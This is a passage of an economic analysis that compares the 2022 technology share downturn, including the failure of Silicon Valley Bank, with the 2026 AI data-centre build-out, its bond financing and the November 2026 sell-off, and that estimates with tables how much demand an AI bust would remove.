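Inflation reached 9.1 percent in June 2022, its highest in four decades. The Federal Reserve raised its policy rate from near zero in March to between 4.25 and 4.5 percent in December. Higher rates did the most damage to shares whose profits were expected furthest in the future, as they had in 2000. The S&P 500 fell 19 percent over the year and the Nasdaq Composite fell 33 percent. The changes below for the two best and two worst sectors come from SIFMA's *December 2022 Market Metrics* (2022), and those for the other sectors come from S&P's sector indexes. None of these changes includes dividends.

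| Sector | Change in 2022 (%) |
|---|---|
| Energy | +59.0 |
| Utilities | −1.4 |
| Consumer staples | −3 |
| Health care | −4 |
| Industrials | −7 |
| Financials | −12 |
| Materials | −14 |
| Real estate | −28 |
| Information technology | −29 |
| Consumer discretionary | −37.6 |
| Communication services | −40.4 |

The two worst sectors in 2022 consisted largely of technology companies, though neither was classified as technology. Communication services included Alphabet and Meta, and consumer discretionary included Amazon and Tesla. Fox Business' *S&P 500 wraps worst year since 2008* reported that an index of growth shares lost about 30.5 percent, while an index of value shares lost 7.7 percent.

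The 2022 downturn was a partial rotation, in which several sectors nearly held steady but only energy rose. Energy shares rose mainly because oil and gas became scarcer after Russia invaded Ukraine. They made up less than 3 percent of the index at the start of the year, so their gain lifted it by less than 2 percentage points. The gain also financed little new activity, as drilling investment rose by $23 billion in 2022, or about 0.1 percent of GDP.

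The returns of 17 American sectors in 2022 had a correlation of −0.81 with their returns over the previous two years, according to CME Group, so the biggest winners had generally become the biggest losers. The pattern reversed again in the first three weeks of 2023, when communication services led the market with a gain of 9.6 percent (S&P Global, 2023).

### Layoffs, growth and savings

Technology companies began cutting staff in large numbers in late 2022. Meta announced 11,000 job cuts in November, and Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft announced about 40,000 between them by the end of January 2023. Layoffs.fyi, a website that tracks technology layoffs, counted roughly 165,000 worldwide in 2022 and 260,000 in 2023.

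American employers as a whole added more than 4 million jobs in 2022, and unemployment ended the year at 3.5 percent. There were almost two vacancies for every unemployed person. By the test Abraham and Katz proposed, other employers were looking for workers.

Early estimates showed output shrinking in the first two quarters of 2022, and many people thought a recession had begun. Later revisions showed slight growth in the second quarter. Real GDP grew 2.5 percent in 2022 and 2.9 percent in 2023.

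Housing had supported the economy after 2001, but in 2022 mortgage rates more than doubled and home building fell. Support came instead from households spending extra savings from the pandemic, when the government sent them checks and there was less to spend money on. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimated these savings at $2.1 trillion in August 2021 and about $500 billion in March 2023, a decline of around $1 trillion a year.

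S&P 500 companies lost about $8 trillion of market value in 2022, roughly as many dollars as shareholders lost in the dot-com crash. A loss of that size again implied a cut in yearly spending of $240 billion to $400 billion, well below what households were drawing from their savings. The comparison is loose, because wealthy families owned most of the shares while the extra savings were spread more widely, but it helps explain why such a large loss had so little visible effect on consumption.

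Households had spent their pandemic money by about 2024, so it would not cushion an AI bust, but interest rate cuts might. In 2022 the Federal Reserve was trying to slow the economy and did not want to offset the fall in shares. If inflation allowed, it could cut rates in response to an AI bust, and after the rate rises of 2026 it would have more room to do so than it had under Yellen in 2016.

### Silicon Valley Bank

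The most serious financial damage came in March 2023, sixteen months after the Nasdaq's peak. Silicon Valley Bank held the cash of thousands of young technology companies. Investors had invested heavily in these companies during the boom, and the bank's deposits tripled to $189 billion between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021. The bank put much of this money into long-term government-backed bonds.

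Such bonds are safe from default but lose value when interest rates rise. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5 percent a year and cost $100 is worth about $80 if new bonds pay 4 percent. A bank that holds the bond for ten years gets its $100 back, but Silicon Valley Bank could not wait that long because investors had stopped funding its customers, who were withdrawing their deposits to pay wages.

On March 8 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. More than 90 percent of its deposits were above the $250,000 limit on federal insurance, and many of its customers shared the same investors, who told them to withdraw their money. Customers withdrew $42 billion on March 9 and had asked for about $100 billion more when regulators closed the bank on March 10. Signature Bank in New York failed that weekend, and First Republic in San Francisco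 failed on May 1.

The government protected every depositor at the first two banks, including those with balances above the insurance limit. The Federal Reserve offered other banks loans against their bonds at face value, so a bank whose $100 bond had fallen to $80 could borrow $100 against it instead of selling it. The runs subsided, and the economy kept growing.

The bank failed because its bonds lost value while depositors were withdrawing money, and the rate increases contributed to both. Falling technology shares alone would not have caused the failure. If rates fell in an AI bust, safe bonds would gain value, making the same combination less likely. A lender whose depositors all depend on AI could still face a run, and one that had lent to data centers could suffer defaults, which cause losses that a loan against government bonds cannot recover.

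### Lower share prices without lower capital spending

The 2022 downturn is arguably a poor guide because technology companies kept investing while their share prices fell. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta raised their combined capital spending from around $125 billion in 2021 to around $150 billion in 2022. Their suppliers did not lose orders, so other spending did not have to make up for a fall in investment.

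The objection is sound. The 2022 downturn tested how much a fall in share wealth hurts consumption, but under unusually favorable conditions. The shale bust of 2014 to 2016 tested the effect of losing investment, but the industry was too small for its shares to matter much to household wealth. An AI bust could combine both losses, and neither episode gives direct evidence of their combined effect.

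The experience of 2022 hints that falling share prices reduce construction more when companies depend on outside investors. Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value that year, but the company cut capital spending by only about an eighth in 2023 because it could pay from its own profits. Young companies that relied on outside investors did not have that option, and American venture capital funding roughly halved between 2021 and 2023.

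## 2023 to 2026: the AI build-out, its financing and the fall in AI shares

In 2022 Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta paid for their data centers mostly out of profits, so a slump in their shares did little to slow construction. For 2026 they planned to spend about five times as much and were borrowing much of the money.

| Year | Capital spending by the four companies ($ billion) | As a share of US GDP (%) |
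|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 150 | 0.5 |
| 2024 | 250 | 0.9 |
| 2025 | 410 | 1.3 |
| 2026 (planned) | 740 | 2.3 |

The figures up to 2025 are rounded from the companies' accounts. The 2026 figure is the sum of the plans listed in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026): about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) gave a similar figure, $745 billion, in July.

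The shares of GDP are rough. The companies also build abroad, and Amazon's total includes warehouses. But the table leaves out Oracle, the AI labs and the smaller firms that rent out computing power.

Telephone and network companies invested roughly 1.2 percent of American output in 2000, a share that AI investment passed in 2025. AI investment is still far smaller than the British railway boom, which took about 7 percent of output in 1847. American businesses spent about 4 percent of output on software, computers and communications equipment in 2000, but much of that was ordinary office spending, which the table for AI excludes.

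By late October 2026 the four companies and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by Stanciuc in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (2026). About $1.3 trillion was for future leases and $1.9 trillion for other orders, such as those for equipment and energy. Alphabet had committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta more than $800 billion.

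That is about a tenth of a year's American output. At the end of 1845, British railway investors still owed instalments worth a quarter or more of a year's British output. Those instalments delayed a fall in construction, and AI commitments could do the same.

However, the $3 trillion combines orders due within months with leases that run for up to 30 years. A lease that costs $1 billion a year for 30 years adds $30 billion to the total, although at an interest rate of 6 percent those payments are worth about $13.8 billion today. Some of the money is for other things, such as Meta's consumer devices. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 noted in *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026) that the total also leaves out existing leases and debt.

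### From cash flow to borrowed money

Free cash flow is the cash a company has left from its operations after capital spending. Oracle was the first of the five companies to run out of it, followed by Alphabet and Meta. Goldman Sachs estimates that the five together had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

They have filled the gap largely with bonds. The five sold about $121 billion of bonds in 2025, by Bank of America's count, compared with an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024. By early November 2026 they had sold $296 billion for the year, equal to 36 percent of their capital spending, according to a report by Goldman credit strategist Amanda Lynam, summarized by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *美股科技股重挫后，高盛称AI债务供给压力正在信用市场累积* (2026). About $67 billion came in a single week. Microsoft sold more than $25 billion, its first dollar bonds since 2017, less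 than a day after Goldman predicted that it would not need to borrow that quarter.

Goldman thought some companies were borrowing early because they feared lenders would become less willing. Meta gave a similar reason in an October filing. It was considering raising "hundreds of billions" of dollars over several years and wanted to do so before competitors used up the available finance, 华尔街见闻 reported in *全球投资级企业债利差创一年半新高*. Goldman expected the five companies to sell $440 billion of bonds in 2027, and expected about $300 billion more in borrowing for individual projects.

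A hyperscaler can also lease a data center that someone else raises the money to build. Often a developer does this by borrowing from banks or from private credit funds, which lend directly to companies using money from insurers, pension funds and wealthy individuals. The hyperscaler then reports less debt but still owes the rent.

Smaller firms depend much more on lenders. CoreWeave borrows money to buy AI chips and rents out access to them. In November, SpaceX, the rocket company that now also develops AI, had to offer a yield of 8.3 percent to sell $32 billion of debt. Luke Lango, a technology analyst quoted in *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'* (Lichtenberg, 2026), took this as a sign that weaker AI borrowers such as CoreWeave were losing access to credit.

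Investors were still willing to finance the strongest AI labs. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, in the middle of the sell-off, after the company raised $81 billion by selling new shares. It could spend that money on computing power.

Estimates of total AI debt differ. Bloomberg counted more than $450 billion of borrowing for AI in the year to late October. A month later, EconoTimes' *CCC Bond Spreads Top 1,200 Basis Points as Credit Stress Splits* (2026) put AI-related issuance at $705 billion. New borrowing in those weeks explains part of the difference, but the two counts probably also define AI debt differently.

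### If a large tenant stopped paying

Suppose a small data center firm builds a $10 billion site for a single AI lab. Its shareholders put in $2 billion and its bondholders lend $3 billion. Banks and private credit funds lend the other $5 billion, secured by the site, so they have first claim on its value.

Then the lab stops paying. If the firm can find new customers only at much lower prices, the site might be worth $6 billion. The shareholders lose everything, the bondholders lose $2 billion of their $3 billion, and the secured lenders get all their money back. If the site is worth only $4 billion, the bondholders also lose everything and the secured lenders lose $1 billion.

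A steep fall in value is plausible because a large lab rents computing power from many firms. If the lab failed, those firms would all seek new customers at once, and the price of computing power would drop.

OpenAI is the most worrying example. At the end of November its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, unchanged from two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its internal target, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over roughly five years. That averages $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's current revenue.

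Oracle in turn rents sites from developers. In 2025 banks led by JPMorgan Chase and MUFG arranged about $38 billion of loans for two sites that the developer Vantage was building for Oracle. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would still owe rent on those sites. Oracle's shareholders would take the first losses, and the banks would be in danger only if Oracle could not pay either. When news of OpenAI's revenue shortfall came out, Oracle's shares fell to their lowest in more than three years.

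Meta or Microsoft would be a much safer tenant, because either could pay the rent on an empty building from its other profits. Their size is a reason to expect wasted spending to rise sharply before defaults do.

Insurers, pension funds and bond funds, the usual buyers of highly rated corporate bonds, bore most of the telecom losses after 2000 without a run. Anyone with a broad corporate bond fund now lends to AI companies. By early November 2026, American borrowers with good (investment-grade) credit ratings had sold 27 bond issues of $10 billion or more that year. AI-related deals made up about two-thirds of the $501 billion raised.

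Banks' exposure is harder to trace because they lend to private credit funds as well as to developers. Many of the private credit funds open to individuals let investors withdraw only about 5 percent of the fund each quarter. This limit slows a run, but a fund that refuses withdrawals may frighten investors in other funds.

Suppliers and customers could lose money too. Oracle told investors in October that it planned to rely more on credit from suppliers and advance payments from customers. A supplier that delivers chips now and is paid later is lending to Oracle. Makers of telephone equipment also gave their customers credit in the late 1990s, and lost billions when those customers failed.

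### What the companies could cancel

How fast construction fell would depend on which commitments the companies could escape. An announced budget for a future year is not binding until the company signs contracts. A signed lease normally binds the tenant for its initial term, even if the building stands empty. Orders for chips and other equipment are often binding too, although most end sooner.

Bloomberg's total is a poor guide to how much the companies would still have to spend if they changed their plans, because they report their commitments in different ways and a lease can be much more flexible than its size suggests.

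In October 2025, for example, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl took 80 percent of a venture to build Meta's data center in Louisiana for about $27 billion, largely with money from bond investors. Meta kept 20 percent and agreed to rent the site for an initial four years, with options to renew. If Meta leaves within the first 16 years, it may have to compensate the venture for a fall in the site's value, up to a limit. The bonds run until 2049, so bondholders are relying on this guarantee and on Meta or another tenant wanting the site for decades.

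If the hyperscalers decided to cut back, their existing orders would probably keep construction going for some time. Smaller firms might stop much sooner because they need new loans to continue. As of late October there was no sign of a general cutback. Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, told analysts that the company expected to keep "investing aggressively".

### Rotations before the autumn of 2026

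In the second week of December 2025, investors sold AI shares and bought materials, industrial, financial and health care companies, as Ma reported in *There have been head fakes before, but this time may be different* (2025). Oracle's latest results had renewed fears about excessive spending. The gains in industrial and financial shares, which usually suffer before a recession, fit a rotation well. Jeremy Siegel of the Wharton School thought it might last, but noted that there had been "so many head fakes in the past".

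A larger sell-off followed early in 2026. By February 5, software shares in the S&P 500 had fallen nearly 30 percent from their October peak, but the index was only 2.6 percent below its record high because energy, materials and consumer staples had risen, according to Pringle. The immediate cause of the sell-off was new Anthropic software for tasks such as legal work and data analysis.

The price pattern was a rotation. Investors sold software makers because they thought AI might work well enough to replace them. In Pastor and Veronesi's terms, these were companies that the new technology would displace. Their fall is therefore weak evidence of how other shares would behave in a bust caused by disappointment with AI.

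AI shares had also become cheaper relative to profits by the spring. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI trade is over*, reported in April that Nvidia's shares were trading at about 20 times expected profits, down from more than 30. Its profits had kept growing while its share price stood still for about nine months. Technology companies as a group had become cheaper by this measure than makers of consumer staples. David Royal, chief investment officer of the financial company Thrivent, agreed that the bubble might already have burst unnoticed.

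Any fall in AI valuations in December was soon reversed. Shares in Micron, which makes memory chips, rose nearly 800 percent in the year before a sharp sell-off in the middle of 2026. Rosa & Roubini (2026), a consultancy, reported that chip makers then lost more than $1.3 trillion of market value, that Micron fell about 13 percent in one session and that South Korea's main index fell 10 percent. Investors moved money into health care, utilities and consumer staples. Because investors usually favour these sectors when they fear a recession, the move was weaker evidence of confidence in the wider economy than the December rotation. However, the Dow reached a record in early July while chip shares plunged.

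Investors also moved into insurers and small companies. The Information's *Where Investors Are Going to Escape AI* reported that bursts of buying worth billions of dollars had an outsize effect on these quieter parts of the market. A $1 billion purchase is large relative to the value of a regional insurer, though tiny relative to Nvidia's. Part of the rise in such shares may therefore reflect the small size of their market rather than greater optimism about insurance.

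AI shares recovered after each of these rotations, and the S&P 500 reached a record close on October 6. The hyperscalers also kept raising their spending plans. The episodes are good evidence that investors will buy other shares when they lose interest in AI, but they don't show what happens when AI companies stop ordering chips and buildings.

### The November sell-off

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, and many of their candidates had promised to restrict data centers. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite entered a correction as investors worried that data center construction would slow, as Almazora reported in *Markets plunge* (2026). The S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent that day, and the Nasdaq-100, which tracks the largest nonfinancial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, fell 6.4 percent.

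The selling probably went well beyond technology, because AI shares alone can hardly explain the S&P 500's loss. If half of the index by value had fallen as far as the Nasdaq-100, that would account for 3.2 percentage points of the loss. The other half would still have had to fall by 2.4 percent to produce the rest.

Eight days later, on November 13, trading again looked like a sector rotation. Technology shares fell 1.7 percent while consumer staples rose 1.4 percent, energy rose 1 percent and the Dow edged up, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the day before.

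The next week was the worst of the sell-off. The losses on November 19 were too broad for a sector rotation. More than 90 percent of the shares in the S&P 500 fell that day, according to the Associated Press figures in ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026). The Dow lost 2.2 percent, almost as much as the Nasdaq, which lost 2.3 percent. The Russell 2000 also lost 2.2 percent, though few of the small companies in it have much to do with AI.

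At midday on November 20, the Dow and the equal-weighted S&P 500 were both up, and Lango wrote that "Money is leaving tech, not the market." By the close, the Dow had fallen 1.9 percent and the Russell 2000 about 2.8 percent. The S&P 500 lost 3.7 percent, its seventh daily loss in a row, Inquisitr reported in *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026). Micron, Broadcom, Nvidia and AMD, four of the American chip companies large enough to move that index, fell by roughly 12 to 14 percent.

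The S&P 500 ended that day about 11.6 percent below its October record. At the November 20 close it was still up 0.9 percent for the year, although Faridi reported that the sell-off had wiped out its gains. It was the Nasdaq that had lost its gains.

The table below compares the week of the crash with what followed. The changes are based on closing levels published by Xinhua and the Associated Press, including those in ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026). The latest Russell 2000 figures come from 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 1.4% as Nasdaq Leads a Broad Tech Retreat* (2026).

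| Index | November 13 to 20 (%) | November 20 to December 3 (%) | December 4 (%) | 2026 to December 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | −10.0 | +9.5 | −2.4 | +4.1 |
| S&P 500 | −8.6 | +7.2 | −1.5 | +6.6 |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | −8.0 | +6.3 | −0.8 | +5.6 |
| Russell 2000 | −7.5 | +7.7 | −0.4 | +11.6 |

In the week to November 20, shares in small companies fell nearly as much as the S&P 500, so an investor who moved from an S&P 500 fund into small companies on November 13 would have avoided only about an eighth of the loss.

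The recovery was almost as broad. On November 23 the S&P 500 had its best day since April 2025, after Nvidia unexpectedly reinstated Huang. Associated Press' *Stocks jump to close out erratic week* (2026) reported that four out of five shares in the index rose on November 27 and that the index gained 5.6 percent over the week. Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were still on course for their worst November since 2008. The PHLX index of chip makers fell by a quarter over October and November.

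Investors may have sold shares outside AI because they thought an AI slump would hurt the whole economy, or because they needed to cover losses on AI. Selling for the second reason would be less serious and easier to reverse. The quick recovery in small companies' shares fits forced or frightened selling better than a lasting change in what investors expected those companies to earn.

A study by the broker E*Trade found that five of 14 S&P 500 corrections since 1983 turned into bear markets. A deeper fall is therefore a serious possibility, though not the usual outcome.

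### Early December

The Dow rose for seven sessions in a row from November 23 to December 2, its longest run since May 2025. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026) described investors moving from technology into health care and other cheaper shares. That description fits December 2, when health care rose 1.7 percent, seven of the 11 sectors gained and Nvidia fell more than 3 percent.

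The winning streak was mostly a rebound that included AI shares. From the close on November 20 to the close on December 2, the Dow gained 6.5 percent and the Nasdaq 9.2 percent. AI shares fell on some of those days, but they led the rallies of November 23 and November 27, which produced much of the gain. On November 30 the Dow rose only about 0.1 percent, to 50,823.73 (Revell, 2026, *Stocks wrap up negative November on a positive note*).

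The Dow is also a poor measure of companies outside AI. Its 30 members include Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as Caterpillar, which sells generators to data centers. It weights companies by share price rather than size. The Russell 2000 and a count of rising and falling shares are better measures.

By those tests, December 4 was closer to a rotation than the winning streak was, even though every main index fell. Technology shares lost more than 3.8 percent after the report on OpenAI's revenue and another that Nvidia would file its accounts late. CoreWeave fell 12 percent. But an hour before the close, more shares in the S&P 500 had risen than fallen, according to the Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). An equal-weighted index would therefore have done much better than the standard one. The Russell 2000 lost only 0.4 percent, and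 share prices rose in London and Frankfurt.

The winners were a mixed group. In the morning, consumer staples were up 2.1 percent and health care 1.7 percent, while industrial shares were down slightly. This is a defensive pattern, and that day's jobs report had shown a small fall in American employment. The grocery chain Kroger and the beauty retailer Ulta rose because their profits had beaten forecasts. Home builders rose because the weak jobs report lowered interest rates, a small example of how a slowdown can help an industry that depends on credit if rates are free to fall.

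Between November 13 and December 4, the Russell 2000 index of small companies fell 0.7 percent, while the S&P 500 fell 3.5 percent and the Nasdaq 3.8 percent. For the year, small companies were up almost three times as much as the Nasdaq. Those figures fit a rotation, but small companies gave investors little protection in the week they most needed it.

### Corporate and government bonds

The clearest rotation may have been in corporate bonds. In September, buyers were cautious about AI companies' bonds but bid eagerly for those of banks and industrial firms, according to Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026). A company selling new bonds usually has to offer a slightly higher yield than its existing bonds pay. In early November, AI borrowers offered about 0.18 percentage points extra, while other borrowers offered less than 0.07.

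The difference of 0.18 points adds $45 million a year to the interest on a $25 billion bond issue, which is little for Microsoft. But new bonds are better evidence of reallocation than share prices, because if an insurer turns down an AI bond and buys a new one from a manufacturer, the manufacturer receives cash that it can spend on a factory.

The spread between corporate and government bond yields also stayed fairly steady. In late October, the average American investment-grade company paid 0.87 percentage points more to borrow than the government did, below the ten-year average of about 1.09. On November 4, that spread was 0.89 points and the high-yield spread was 3.24 points, both just below their March highs. EconoTimes reported that the investment-grade spread widened by only 0.11 points while the S&P 500 fell by nearly 10 percent.

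By Mishkin and White's test, this looks more like the harmless crash of 1962 than like 1907. But Travis King of the investment firm Voya said in October that spreads looked tight for the market as a whole while conditions underneath were a mess. By late November the spread on bonds rated CCC, near the bottom of the scale, had passed 12 percentage points. A company replacing $100 million of such debt would pay about $17 million a year in interest.

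The wide CCC spread is poor evidence of an AI credit crisis, because weak companies of every kind have CCC ratings and high interest rates hurt them whether or not AI is in trouble. But the spread does mean the companies least able to survive a loss of sales were already under strain before any cut in AI spending.

Treasury yields were unusually high for a stock market scare, when investors often buy government bonds and push yields down. On December 2, with the S&P 500 still more than 5 percent below its record, the ten-year yield was 5.08 percent because investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates. In April, Michael Wilson of Morgan Stanley had warned that a yield above 4.5 percent tended to reduce what investors would pay for a given level of profits. High yields may therefore explain some of the fall in shares outside AI. If so, the breadth of the November sell-off is weaker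 evidence that AI's troubles were spreading.

The ten-year yield fell to 5.02 percent on December 4. Xinhua attributed the fall to investors seeking safety, but the timing suggests that the jobs report mattered more. The Associated Press put the yield at 5.07 percent just before the report and 5.01 percent afterwards.

Investors who lend to the government for ten years at 5 percent evidently do not see deflation as the main danger, since a much lower rate would still earn them a real return if prices fell. This should count only slightly against a deflationary bust, because Japanese bond investors failed to foresee deflation in the 1990s.

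## How much demand would be lost if AI spending and share prices fell

An AI bust would reduce American demand mainly because companies would order fewer chips and buildings, and households that own shares would spend less. The drop in household spending would probably be larger, because most data center equipment is imported, and cutting those orders would mainly reduce demand abroad. Economists mostly agree on this, but their forecasts range from a mild slowdown to a deep recession because they disagree about how far share prices could fall and whether lenders and households would panic.

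### The first-round loss

Before any knock-on effects, the yearly loss of demand is

loss = (1 − m) × I + c × W

where I is the cut in AI capital spending, m is its import content (the share that goes to goods made abroad), W is the fall in the value of households' shares, and c is how much less households spend in a year for each dollar of that fall.

If AI companies cut their spending by $250 billion, about a third of what the four largest hyperscalers planned for 2026, American producers would lose $100 billion in sales, assuming 60 percent of the money would have gone to imports. If households also lost $10 trillion of share wealth and spent 2.7 cents less for each dollar lost, demand would fall by another $270 billion. Together, these losses would equal 1.1 percent of America's GDP of about $33.6 trillion, with 0.3 percent from the AI spending cuts and 0.8 percent from lower household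 spending.

| Case | Cut in AI spending ($bn) | Import content (%) | Loss of share wealth ($tn) | Cents per dollar | Lost demand ($bn) | Share of GDP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 250 | 60 | 10 | 2.7 | 370 | 1.1 |
| Shares hold their value | 250 | 60 | 0 | 2.7 | 100 | 0.3 |
| More of the equipment is foreign | 250 | 75 | 10 | 2.7 | 333 | 1.0 |
| Households react less | 250 | 60 | 10 | 2.0 | 300 | 0.9 |
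| Shares fall less | 250 | 60 | 3 | 2.7 | 181 | 0.5 |
| Shares fall twice as far | 250 | 60 | 20 | 2.7 | 640 | 1.9 |
| Severe on most counts | 420 | 60 | 20 | 3.2 | 808 | 2.4 |

The loss of share wealth would reduce demand the most. Companies would have to cut AI spending by about $675 billion, most of what they spend on it, to reduce demand as much as a $10 trillion fall in share prices would.

The formula slightly overstates the household part because some of what people stop buying would also have been imported. If 15 percent of household spending goes to imports, as Baumeister and Kilian assumed for gasoline savings, the $270 billion falls to about $230 billion.

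### How much AI spending goes abroad

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who was President Obama's chief economic adviser, estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that the import content is 75 percent overall. He puts it at close to 90 percent for computers, 80 percent for communications equipment and only about 10 percent for construction. A $10 billion data center might contain $7 billion of computers, $1 billion of communications equipment and $2 billion of construction. At Furman's percentages, $7.3 billion of that would go abroad. He thinks the true share could be higher.

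The import content of the lost spending would depend on what companies cancelled first. Cancelling $100 billion of computer orders would cost American producers about $10 billion, compared with about $90 billion for the same amount of construction. If hyperscalers finished fitting out the buildings they had started but began no new ones, the early losses would fall on American builders and electricians. The worked example uses 60 percent partly for this reason. Furman's measure also leaves out software and research, where more of the money goes to American salaries.

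Furman puts companies' spending on data centers and the equipment in them at about $840 billion a year. Because 60 to 75 percent of that goes to imports, a complete halt would directly remove only $210 billion to $340 billion of domestic demand, or 0.6 to 1.0 percent of GDP.

Earlier estimates made the economy look far more dependent on AI. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*, reported one by Furman himself, who found that growth in the first half of 2025 was close to zero without data centers and information technology. A Columbia Business School article quotes Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor there, as saying that without data centers "we'd basically be in a recession right now."

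Subtracting AI investment from GDP growth overstates how much growth depended on it, unless imported AI equipment is also subtracted from imports. Suppose GDP grows by $100 billion in a year when AI investment rises by $80 billion, of which $60 billion is foreign equipment. Without the AI investment, imports would have been $60 billion lower, so GDP would still have grown by $80 billion, rather than the $20 billion left after subtracting all the investment. Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, made this point in early 2026, when he said that AI investment had added almost nothing to American growth in 2025.

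Furman's newer work also suggests that AI has displaced other projects. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023 and 2024 to 16.1 percent. Over the past year, after adjusting for costs, construction spending fell 22 percent for factories and 13 percent each for offices and warehouses. High interest rates and the end of earlier factory subsidies could explain some of this. Whatever the cause, companies might revive postponed building projects if borrowing became cheaper.

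### How much households spend out of share wealth

Estimates of c mostly lie between 2 and 3.5 cents. Federal Reserve economists put it at about 3.4 cents in 2000 and 2.6 cents in 2019, according to economist Menzie Chinn's Econbrowser post *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (2026). Bigot and Espic estimated 2.7 cents in a study for the Banque de France. In *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, Bivens, an economist at the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, gives a value of 2 cents. He notes that people respond more strongly to changes in the value of their homes.

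The effect of share prices on spending is hard to measure because good economic news raises both. *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (2021), by Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek, got around this by comparing American counties. When the national market rises, residents of a county with large shareholdings gain more than residents of a county with small ones. The three economists found that employment and pay then rose more in shops, restaurants and other local businesses in the county with larger shareholdings, but that employment did not rise in industries selling to the whole country, as should happen if people spend their gains locally. From these responses, they calculated that households spend 3.2 cents a year for each extra dollar of stock wealth.

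Their result suggests that 2.7 cents is reasonable and perhaps slightly low. At 3.2 cents, a $10 trillion loss would cut spending by $320 billion. But their data end in 2015, and share ownership has become more concentrated since then. The Federal Reserve economists gave this as an explanation for the fall in c. For example, if wealthy families spend 2 cents of each dollar gained and everyone else spends 6 cents, the average is 2.8 cents when the wealthy own 80 percent of all shares and 2.4 cents when they own 90 percent.

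*Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (2026), by Mitra and Rapach of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, finds that consumption has become more sensitive to the stock market over time. This can happen even though each dollar of share wealth now affects consumption less (a lower c), because households own far more shares relative to what they spend. Chinn puts shares and mutual funds at 31 percent of household net worth, up from 26 percent in 2000. These holdings are now worth roughly $55 trillion, or about 2.4 times yearly consumption, up from about 1.7 times in 2000. At the Federal Reserve economists' values of c, a 10 percent fall in share prices would have lowered consumption by a little under 0.6 percent in 2000 and would lower it by slightly more than 0.6 percent now.

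Mitra and Rapach used household wealth, shareholdings and estimates of c to project how much consumption would fall if the S&P 500 dropped by 25, 35 or 50 percent. They describe the projected falls as large by historical standards. A rough version of the same calculation, with $55 trillion of shares and a c of 2.7 cents, gives the following.

| Fall in share prices (%) | Loss of wealth ($tn) | Lost spending ($bn a year) | Share of GDP (%) |
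|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14 | 370 | 1.1 |
| 35 | 19 | 520 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 28 | 740 | 2.2 |

The S&P 500 has fallen by more than 25 percent five times since the mid-twentieth century, so the first case has several precedents. The third case is about as large as the dot-com crash.

By comparison, the losses of autumn 2026 were small. Chinn calculated that the $3 trillion drop in the first week of November would reduce consumption by about $80 billion, out of $22.5 trillion a year. On December 4 the S&P 500 was about 7 percent below its October record. If all household shares had fallen by that proportion, households would have lost nearly $4 trillion and would eventually cut their spending by around $100 billion. But the index was still up for the year, and people who had not yet begun to spend October's gains would have little to cut back.

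### Multipliers and lags

A first-round loss of $370 billion, or 1.1 percent of GDP, grows to $555 billion, or about 1.7 percent, with the multiplier of 1.5 from the earlier two-sector example, which counts the knock-on cuts in spending. If the central bank cuts interest rates in response, a multiplier of 1 is more realistic, and the total loss stays at $370 billion.

The dot-com crash shows how much such offsets can matter. At 3.4 cents of spending per dollar of share wealth, the $8 trillion loss implied a spending cut of about 2.6 percent of GDP. That was more than twice the total loss in the basic example, yet the recession was mild. The formula measures the gap that other demand would have to fill and does not forecast GDP.

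Demand would also fall gradually, because families take time to adjust their spending. If they make half of the adjustment in the first year and the rest in the second, a $10 trillion loss of wealth would reduce spending by $135 billion at first and by $270 billion later. If share prices recovered within six months, most of the cut would never happen.

A boom can also stop adding to growth without a bust. GDP grows only if spending rises, so AI investment that stays at $840 billion a year supports many jobs but contributes nothing to growth. The same applies to share prices. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) reports Bigot and Espic's estimate that gains in share wealth produced about half of the 2 percent rise in American consumption in 2025. If share prices had stayed flat for long enough, consumption would have grown by only about 1 percent, and GDP growth would have been around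 0.7 percentage points lower.

### The milder forecasts

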